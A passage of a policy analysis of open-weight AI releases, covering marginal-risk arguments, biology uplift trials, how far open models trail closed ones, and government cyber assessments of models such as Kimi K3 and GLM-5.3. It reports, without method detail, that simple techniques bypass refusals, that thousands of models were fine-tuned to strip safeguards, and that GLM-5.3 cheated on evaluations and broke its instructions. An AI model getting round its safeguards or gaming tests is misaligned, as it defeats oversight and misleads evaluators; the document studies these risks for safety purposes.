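Mistral's main published safety figure is its model's 96.6% refusal rate on malicious cyber requests, the highest Mistral measured among open models. Wallace and colleagues criticised this kind of figure. Mistral could have tried to argue that its model added little risk beyond that of existing open models, since it scored 51% on an independent index of finding, reproducing and repairing security flaws, while two other open models scored 56% and 57%. On one component of that index, however, the preview had scored higher than any other model, partly because several closed models refused the task. Mistral does not appear to have published a test in which it trained the model to be as dangerous as possible.

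The same is true of Amazon (2026), which released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Its announcement compares Ergo with other models on coding and office work. Thinking Machines Lab first offered the successor to Inkling only through its own service. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), it said it planned to publish the weights a week later, once outside safety testing was complete.

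### Marginal risk as a reason to release

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both relied on marginal risk, and the argument for doing so is strong. If an attacker can already download an equally helpful model, withholding a new one protects nobody and denies everyone else its benefits. A developer who ignored marginal risk would withhold harmless models because the subject is frightening.

The argument depends on the existing model being a real substitute. A closed model is a poor substitute because its owner keeps control of it. Equal test scores may not be enough either. Inkling-Small does about as well as Inkling on several coding tests, but more people can afford to run it, because a compressed version needs only one high-end B300 chip and Inkling needs four. Thinking Machines Lab accepts this in principle. It calls a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important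 but not sufficient", and says it considered accessibility and ease of customisation among other factors, but it did not publish a measure of either.

#### How small steps add up

A more serious objection is the moving baseline, and a little notation shows how far it can drift. Let c_n be the highest dangerous-capability score among open-weight models after n releases, and suppose that developers accept any new model that exceeds the current best by no more than a margin ε. Then the rule guarantees only that:

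c_n ≤ c_0 + n·ε

The limit rises with every release, so it doesn't cap the total increase over time. OpenAI judged its model's effect to be small when the model scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests. Ten releases that each added 4 points would raise the score by 40, yet every developer could truthfully report a small increase.

Measurement error makes the drift harder to notice. Wallace and colleagues warn that some of their scores are uncertain by several points. If developers treat any difference within that range as no difference, they can miss a real improvement of two points with each release. Comparing a new model with one from several releases earlier, rather than with the latest one, would reveal the accumulated gain.

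The level used for comparison can also rise quickly. Nemotron 3 Ultra was one of the five open-weight models in Inkling's comparison table in July 2026. In Amazon's tests that December, it scored 3.7% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, against 74.2% for Ergo and 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nemotron was not the best open model in July, and these scores are for ordinary software work, so they don't measure a rise in danger. But a developer held to the level of December's open models would have had a much looser limit than one held to Nemotron's.

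#### A fixed baseline or a ceiling

One remedy is to compare every new model with the tools available on a fixed date. In the notation above, the condition becomes c_n ≤ c_0 + ε for every n, so small steps no longer accumulate. METR similarly advised OpenAI that a developer should ideally publish its thresholds and not revise them for each new model. If new tests make revision necessary, METR suggests settling the new thresholds before anyone runs the tests.

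The other remedy is an absolute ceiling, a level of danger that no open-weight model may exceed, regardless of what else is available. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk so that a series of releases does not gradually reach a High level. OpenAI's comparison with o3 served this purpose. A ceiling defined by the extra help a model gives over existing tools must also specify a date for those tools, or it will rise as they improve.

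With both remedies, the original problem returns once another developer releases a more capable model. Suppose a ceiling forbids releasing a model that scores above 60 on a test, and one developer releases a model that scores 70. Another developer who then withholds a model scoring 65 may protect very few people. A ceiling does the most good when it prevents the first release above it, so it depends on every developer able to build such a model observing it, including those who never agreed to it.

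That is a reason to want a shared ceiling, but a developer's own ceiling is still useful. The more dangerous model may be harder to run or adapt, and some people who could misuse it will choose a less dangerous one. Also, if each developer expects another to release a similar model soon, they can all use that expectation to justify their own releases, which makes it come true. A sensible compromise would apply the ceiling strictly to any model that would be the first to cross it, and allow later ones only on evidence that the existing model is a real substitute for the same attackers.

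Stronger defences are a better reason to raise a ceiling than the spread of dangerous models, because only the defences reduce the danger from a given level of capability. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model too risky to release today may become safer to release later, as people repair vulnerable systems and build better protections.

### What a test before release leaves out

Even a thorough attack is limited to the methods and tools available at the time. Wallace and colleagues used o3 to prepare some of their biology training data, and a later attacker can use a better model for that work. Ergo, which anyone can download, beat GPT-5.5, a much newer OpenAI model than o3, on all seven coding benchmarks in Amazon's comparison. Better tools for attacking an old model matter less if the attacker would rather use the newer model itself. Later attacks on an old model are most dangerous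 when it has some special advantage, such as running on cheaper equipment.

Better data could change the result too. OpenAI's specialist training sets were small and had gaps. The hacking exercises, for example, covered cryptography well but included no real vulnerabilities still unknown to the software's makers. A group with its own laboratory records or a private collection of software flaws could train on material that OpenAI did not have.

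An attacker could also combine the model with other tools. In its tests, OpenAI gave gpt-oss little more than a browser or a command line. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that specialised software, several models working together, or a program that divides a long task among agents might have done better. Earlier research found that people can misuse a combination of models that are each safe alone, for example by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. A test of one model with a few simple tools will miss most of these combinations.

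The assumed attacker may also be too weak. METR noted that OpenAI's exercise excluded anyone with more resources than OpenAI had specified, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights, perhaps without meaning any harm.

The High threshold in biology concerns how much a model helps novices, but no novices took part in OpenAI's tests. A model that fails a hard troubleshooting test can still help a beginner past a step where they would otherwise have given up.

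## How much models add to what people can find for themselves

Measuring marginal uplift takes a trial in which some people have the model and others do not. The uplift is the difference between their chances of success at the same task:

U = p_M − p_0

Here p_M is a person's chance of success with the model and public sources together, and p_0 is the chance with public sources alone.

### Differences, ratios and odds

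Many studies report the ratio p_M / p_0 instead of the difference. The two can point in different directions, as these invented numbers show:

| | Public sources alone | With the model | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard task | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points | 10 | 10.1 |
| Moderately hard task | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | 2.25 |

A release decision depends on how many successes the model adds and how much damage each could do. If 1,000 people attempted each task, the model would add 9 successes on the very hard task and 200 on the other, even though the model looks far more worrying on the very hard task when judged by the ratio.

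The last column uses odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An odds ratio is close to the ordinary ratio of success rates when success is rare and well above it when success is common. Readers often confuse the two ratios, and some abstracts contain the same mistake.

### Trials in the laboratory

In the early controlled studies, people planned biological attacks on paper. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the RAND Corporation compared 15 teams, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well, and found no significant difference in the quality of their plans (p = 0.64). OpenAI ran a similar study with 50 biologists and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by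 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies appeared in early 2024 and used models from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models.

By 2025 models scored very well on written biology tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But nobody knew whether a novice could use such answers to run experiments successfully, so a METR researcher and the research group Active Site set up a trial to find out.

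*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. All ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

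The main measure was completion of all three central tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The published counts give a difference of −1.4 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −10 to +7. The models may have made no difference, but the result is also compatible with their doubling a small chance of success.

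Other measures were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059), and they finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis devised after the results were in, and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

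If that estimate is right, it could matter more for a long project than for a single task. A ratio of 1.42 on each of three tasks would multiply to about 2.9 if success on each were independent of the others. It probably isn't, because a careful person tends to do better on all of them. The team's estimate for completing all three central tasks was only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

The tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial was too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Even a clear result would not translate directly into an estimate of harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill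 Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 and the internet succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison even less clear.

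The most useful result may have come during preparation for the study, when an earlier version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The version used in the trial seemed to have stopped doing this, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

### Trials at a desk

Uplift has been much larger on tasks people can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, usually did one long task each, with or without models. The models included o3,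 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is an uplift of about 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.5. The abstract describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio.

On a virology troubleshooting exam, novices with language models scored 27.7% and those without scored 5.1%. Experts without models scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The evidence is also limited because only ten of the 57 participants answered the written questions, which make up six of the eight question sets. Some participants had tested language models before and may have been better than most novices at getting help from them.

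The UK AI Security Institute reported a slightly larger effect in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Non-experts wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Those with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those using only the internet. The report does not give each group's success rate, so readers can't calculate the uplift in percentage points. An odds ratio of 4.7 could mean that models raised the success rate from 5% to about 20%, or from 50% to about 82%.

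The trial with the most participants found no confirmed uplift in biology. Gupta and colleagues, several of them at Amazon, had 527 people with a little relevant education write plans for mass-casualty attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Some used a search engine and others used an unnamed model that had not yet been released. In the biology part, 49 people had the model from the start, 45 had only search, and 45 wrote a plan with search and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

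The main result is a verdict for each field rather than an estimate with an interval. A field showed "material uplift" only if, for both new and revised plans, scores improved by at least 10% of the scale and the improvement was statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures. Only the radiological field passed. Because the rule is strict, the model may still have helped in the other fields.

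The graders judged that the model had given expert-level instruction in 19% of the biology plans written or revised with it. A model can therefore perform at an expert level without measurably improving people's plans, which is a good reason not to infer uplift from exam scores. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are opinions about what would have worked.

After the trial, Amazon gave the model more safety training and updated the system that screens its conversations. In a new test, the radiological uplift no longer met the criteria. These measures suit a model that runs on a company's own servers, but they would not have protected one with open weights.

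### Why the laboratory results are weaker

The table below puts the results on one scale. The odds ratios for the two laboratory trials, and their approximate intervals, are worked out from the published counts:

| Trial and task | Internet alone | With models | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, three central laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 (0.2–3.0) |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.8 (0.9–3.5) |
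| Romero-Severson and colleagues, laboratory task, first attempt | 20% | 60% | 6 (0.4–100) |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer-based problems | about 5% | over 17% | 4.2 (2.6–6.9) |
| AISI, written protocols | not given | not given | 4.7 (2.8–7.9) |

The intervals overlap a little, so the gap between laboratory and desk is likely but not certain. Several things could explain it.

A written question tests one decision, whereas an experiment fails if any of its steps goes wrong. Specialists also write exam questions in technical language and include the details that matter. A novice in a laboratory has to notice the problem, work out what to ask, and judge whether the answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues think this is one reason benchmarks overstate how much models help beginners.

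Some skills are also easier to show than to describe. Biologists call this practical know-how tacit knowledge, and many people count on the lack of it to stop amateurs. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

But the models in that trial gave a lot of bad advice. On one task they often supplied incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported on the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They concluded that the models' frequent errors had held people back, as well as missing tacit knowledge. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

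The reason novices failed matters for predicting uplift from later models. If they failed mainly because they lacked hands-on skill, a better model would change little. If they failed because the model's instructions listed the wrong materials, a better model would remove that obstacle, and the trial's result is already out of date. The transcripts suggest that wrong instructions were at least part of the problem, but only another laboratory trial can show how much a better model would raise success rates.

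Novices also got less from the models than the models could provide. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often outperformed novices using models. On one molecular biology exam, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with models averaged 25.3%. People who learn when to rely on models could gain more even if the models stay the same.

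It is less clear that consulting a model more often improves results. AISI mentions internal laboratory studies in which novices succeeded at hard tasks with a model's help, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. Even where the relationship exists, it may arise only because persistent people both ask more questions and finish more experiments.

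Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity specialists rely too much on inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial gives them some support, since more than half of the novices without models learned cell culture, a skill people usually pick up from a mentor. But a high success rate without a model leaves less for the model to add, so the result is more a reason to worry about biological misuse in general than about releasing weights.

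All the laboratory participants were novices, and models may affect other people quite differently. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that specialists mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting, while experts in neighbouring fields can use a model to work in an unfamiliar one. These experts already know how to work in a laboratory and are more likely than novices to notice a wrong answer. A trial of novices could therefore find little uplift from a model that would considerably help a chemist do biology.

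### Old models, and none with the safeguards stripped

The named models in the 2025 and 2026 trials date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic has since moved from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5, which did very well in *ReproBAIT*. AISI reported in late 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that lag has held, anyone can now download a model more capable than those Hong and colleagues gave their participants. Ergo's coding results also suggest this, though coding is only indirect evidence about biology. Nobody has repeated the laboratory trial with a 2026 model.

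No published trial appears to have given people an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The Active Site trial came closest, because its models ran without safety classifiers, but they were closed models and kept any refusal training from their developers. The gap is strange because Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

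The missing trial might have given a similar answer for mid-2025 models. Zhang and colleagues left the models' ordinary safeguards in place, and 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. If refusals rarely hindered participants, removing the safeguards would have added little. But that figure comes mostly from what people wrote in their answers, and someone who gave up on a question after a refusal might not have mentioned it. The exam questions were also less obviously alarming than a request from someone planning an attack.

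Refusals are likely to matter more for later closed models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. A developer can't rely on the same safeguards after releasing a model's weights, so uplift measured on a closed model with safeguards may underestimate the uplift from an equally capable open one.

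### Whether ignorance protects anyone when the facts are public

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing facts if a user supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by asking 1,000 questions with and without the source text. Circuit breaking was better than filtering at stopping the model from using the supplied text, but no defence worked once the attacker also fine-tuned the model.

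O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right text to give a model could use the same search directly. The text is a public source, so p_0 in the notation above already includes whatever a person can do with it, and a model that only repeats a passage its user has just found adds almost nothing.

The argument that models add little to what is already public is convincing for a single fact on a single page. It is weaker for a long project, where someone has to find many documents, decide which to trust and fit them together. Everyone in the Active Site trial had the internet, yet only 9 of 153 people completed the central tasks. Public information can still be hard to use, and a model could add a lot by explaining and combining it.

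For one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the models' advantage disappeared. People with models scored 53.4%, and people without them scored 58.2%. Perhaps the models had helped on other tasks largely by finding the right information, which participants already had here. But the comparison is flawed because the models did not receive the paper themselves, some of them refused to help, and the researchers accidentally left a required part out of the participants' instructions.

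Anyone deciding on a release needs to know whether a model that lacks knowledge of a subject can search and combine sources on it as well as a knowledgeable one. Such a model might not search for the right technical terms, or might rely on a bad source because nothing it has learned contradicts it. The novices in the Active Site trial had much the same trouble when models gave them wrong answers. But a model with general scientific knowledge may be able to learn a new subject quickly from a few good reviews.

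How much models add to what people can find for themselves is still an open question, and the *Deep Ignorance* models are poorly suited to answering it. O'Brien and colleagues trained them to answer single questions and skipped the further training that would have made them fluent assistants or agents. A proper test would need two capable agents, identical except that one was trained on filtered data, with the same search tool and questions whose answers are spread over several documents.

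Even a perfect filter can remove only the uplift a model provides, because people can still use public sources. In the Active Site trial, the upper end of the interval for uplift on the central tasks was about 7 percentage points, so removing all the relevant biology from those models would probably have lowered the novices' success rate on those tasks by no more than that. Nobody has measured this limit for trained scientists using a current model.

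Measuring it would take a large trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 7.8 · [p_0(1 − p_0) + p_M(1 − p_M)] / U²

Detecting a rise from 5% to 20% takes about 70 people per group, close to the number in the Active Site trial, while detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 per group. To measure a filter's effect, researchers would have to compare people using a filtered model with people using an otherwise identical unfiltered one. If the filter removes only part of the uplift, the difference between these groups would be smaller than the full uplift, so the groups would have to be larger.

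## What released open-weight models show

A trial of marginal uplift takes months, and by the time it ends people can often download better models than the ones it tested. Researchers can learn some things faster from open-weight models already released, such as how capable they are, how people have altered them and what harm people have done with them. A developer who justifies a release by its marginal risk needs to know how capable these models are, because the best one already available is the baseline.

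### How many months behind

Researchers usually describe that baseline by how long it trails the best closed models. Suppose the best open-weight model on day t scores s on some test. Its lag is:

lag(t) = t − T(s)

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. It measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, lagged by 177 days.

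How far open models lag depends on when it is measured. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. The model's score then stayed the same, so the lag grew by a day every day. Measuring on release day therefore understates the average lag.

Epoch AI avoids this by averaging over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six months when Epoch required the open model to score higher instead of accepting a statistical tie.

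Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task they can complete, measured in hours of human work. It estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its estimate is close to Epoch's. Task length doubles about every 5.5 months among closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can.

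Mozilla puts the doubling time for open models at only 3.9 months. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Epoch's figures give little support for that, since the lag it found was slightly longer in early 2026 than its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

Tests of hacking ability give somewhat longer lags than these general measures:

| What the estimate compares | Published | Lag |
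|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch Capabilities Index | May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Length of tasks, Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| General ability, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Hacking, AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

All of these may be too short. *How far behind are open models?* measured how long after a closed model an open model first passed each score threshold on 17 benchmarks. The lag was 4–6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private ones. Epoch suggests that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public tests. The lag on private benchmarks is probably the better guide to what a misuser would get, because their problem won't be on a public test either.

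Closed laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so open models trail the true frontier by more than any of these figures. This larger gap matters for predicting what open models will be able to do next year, but less for misuse today, since the public can't use the unreleased models.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Government testers at AISI have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short tasks and a set of longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

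In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, shortly before its weights became public. Their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), relies on two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code, and scores how far it gets towards exploiting each one. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

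The table gives the results. The average ExploitBench score for the leading US models comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to the most severe level, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
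| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. If the rate is 10%, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, compared with $85 for the closed models it resembled.

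The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one. It had a route deliberately built into it, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once somebody has given it access.

The evaluators call their assessment of Kimi K3 preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so they estimated the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They also tested the model as Moonshot served it, but someone with the weights could train it further on hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The assessment doesn't establish how capable that training could make it.

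The scores also overstate the practical gap because the testers switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The relevant comparison for a criminal is between Kimi K3 and the help he can get from closed models despite their safeguards, and nobody measured that.

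### How soon the baseline moved

The assessment was out of date within a month. Z.AI, known in China as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and ChinaTechNews reported in *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) that it had scored 54.4% on ExploitBench. This is the developer's own figure, so it may not be strictly comparable with the government scores of 24% for GLM-5.2 and 32% for Kimi K3. If the scores are comparable, a new model scoring 50% would have raised the open-weight record by 18 points in July but would not have raised it in late August.

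Anthropic researchers then tested GLM-5.3 and reported that it can build complete attacks on software without human help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic had introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it knew of with that ability, only five months earlier and had restricted it to trusted defenders. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests.

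Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when open ones look dangerous, but other evidence supports the main finding. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running summary of its research, describes an experiment on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

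It is less clear how close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Two models can both build a complete attack while one does so far more often.

Scores can also be too high because a model found a shortcut. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports on tests by the security firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 carried out multistage attacks in some evaluations and violated its instructions in others. A correct answer obtained by cheating is weak evidence that the model could break into a system without that shortcut.

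According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed data related to hacking from both the main training text and the later reinforcement learning for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while trying to keep general coding skill. The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A recovery experiment on this model would be valuable because it would test data filtering at about 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models.

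Refusals are a separate safeguard. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that refusals that held for direct requests failed almost completely under a simple technique.

### Biology needs its own measurements

Moonshot's decision shows why a model's overall lag can be misleading. A model can be three months behind overall and much further behind in a subject its developer left out. It could also be further ahead in a subject its developer trained it on heavily. AISI warns against inferring anything about other abilities from its hacking results.

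The joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered hacking, software engineering, mathematics and scientific knowledge, but a model's general knowledge of science is only loosely related to its ability to help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's tests from August 2025 are more relevant, but the open models tested are far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in general ability, so their scores are a poor baseline for what open models can do in biology in late 2026.

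A useful assessment of a current open model would repeat OpenAI's biology tests on a version with its refusals removed. Otherwise, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refused to answer.

### Altered copies in circulation

By about 2025, people had published thousands of text models that Casper and colleagues describe as fine-tuned to disable safeguards. This shows that removing refusals is common practice, but many of the models may be small, old or near-duplicates, and the figure doesn't measure downloads or users.

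Download counts would help only a little. One person may download the same model many times, an automated program may download it without anyone reading its answers, and a company may download it once and serve it to thousands of people. A single public copy may also be enough to spread a dangerous capability. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight use is so scattered that researchers struggle to track where models go and how people use them.

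In tests published in July 2026, two publicly downloadable models that had been altered to remove their refusals complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. Researchers have also removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, so size does not prevent this.

A model's size does limit who can run it once its safeguards are removed. At one byte per parameter, a model of 3 trillion parameters needs about 38 H100 chips just to hold its weights. Renting them costs about $150 an hour at the $4 per chip assumed earlier. Most individuals couldn't afford to leave that running, but a small business could. Someone could also run one copy and sell access to it, so that customers would need neither the chips nor the skill to remove the safeguards.

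### Recorded misuse, by kind

The best-established harm from open-weight models is synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making them. The open weights probably made a difference, because a company running a closed generator could have blocked such requests and reported the users.

This harm did not depend on scarce knowledge, so it is weak evidence about whether filtering would keep a text model from helping with a weapon. It does show that people will modify released models for a criminal purpose and share the results.

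Casper and colleagues also report that researchers have found text models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. We know these models exist, but it is much harder to know how much damage people have done with them.

For several other crimes, the evidence concerns AI in general. Bengio and colleagues describe well-documented use of AI in scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, but say there is still only limited systematic data on how common and severe such use is. They also report that criminals and government-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Much of that evidence comes from AI companies' own security analyses. A company can detect misuse of its own service far more easily than misuse of a model on someone else's computer, so these analyses probably undercount cases involving open weights.

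By July 2026, counter-terrorism researchers had recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people used AI for practical help. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, but the total does not separate open-weight models from closed ones.

In the Firefox experiment, researchers showed that an open-weight model can produce working attacks at a modest price, but the experiment is not a record of crime. Even less evidence supports the fear of a biological attack using an open-weight model. That evidence consists of exams, written plans and laboratory trials, none of which measures how often anyone would attempt such an attack.

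### How much a short list of cases can tell

Few recorded cases of a given kind of misuse would be reassuring if investigators found most of them. Suppose that N incidents have occurred and that each has a chance q of being both discovered and traced to an open-weight model. The expected number of recorded cases is N·q. If the record shows none, a standard calculation gives an approximate upper limit, with 95% confidence:

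N ≤ 3 / q

If investigators would trace 90% of incidents, having no recorded cases means there were probably no more than three, but if they would trace only 1%, there could have been 300. For fraud or reconnaissance before a cyberattack, the share traced may well be close to 1%, because the victim sees a convincing message or an intrusion and cannot tell which model produced it. Even after an arrest, police have to examine the suspect's computer and recognise what they find.

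A mass-casualty attack would be hard to miss, although investigators might not learn whether a model had helped. The main difficulty is that too little time has passed since release. If a release caused an average of one additional attack per decade, a serious increase, there would still be about a 97% chance of no additional attack in the first four months. GLM-5.3 has been available for roughly that long, so its record isn't yet enough to distinguish a harmless release from one that causes an additional attack every decade.

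Treating availability as harm is the opposite mistake. People who download a model stripped of its safeguards may be security researchers, novelists or users annoyed by needless refusals. A fraudster who used an open-weight model might have done just as well with a closed one, in which case releasing the open one made little difference.

Open models also help defenders. Before launching GLM-5.3, Z.AI and its partners used it to find 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, according to ChinaTechNews. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the hosting site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because criminals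 can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Neither example shows whether defenders gain more than attackers, but counting only misuse would omit the defenders' gains.

Better records could narrow some of these gaps. Police could note which model a suspect used and whether it had been altered, and companies that rent out computing power could report how often customers run versions with the safeguards removed. Comparing the months before and after a major release would then help show whether the release had changed anything. The hosting data would still miss people who run models on their own machines, and people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to run them that way.

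## How high a recovery cost would be high enough

The right minimum recovery cost for a regulator to require depends on who could pay it, what they would do with the knowledge, and what everyone else would lose if the developer kept the weights private. Arithmetic can show which of these questions matter most, but it can't settle them.

### A simple model of expected harm

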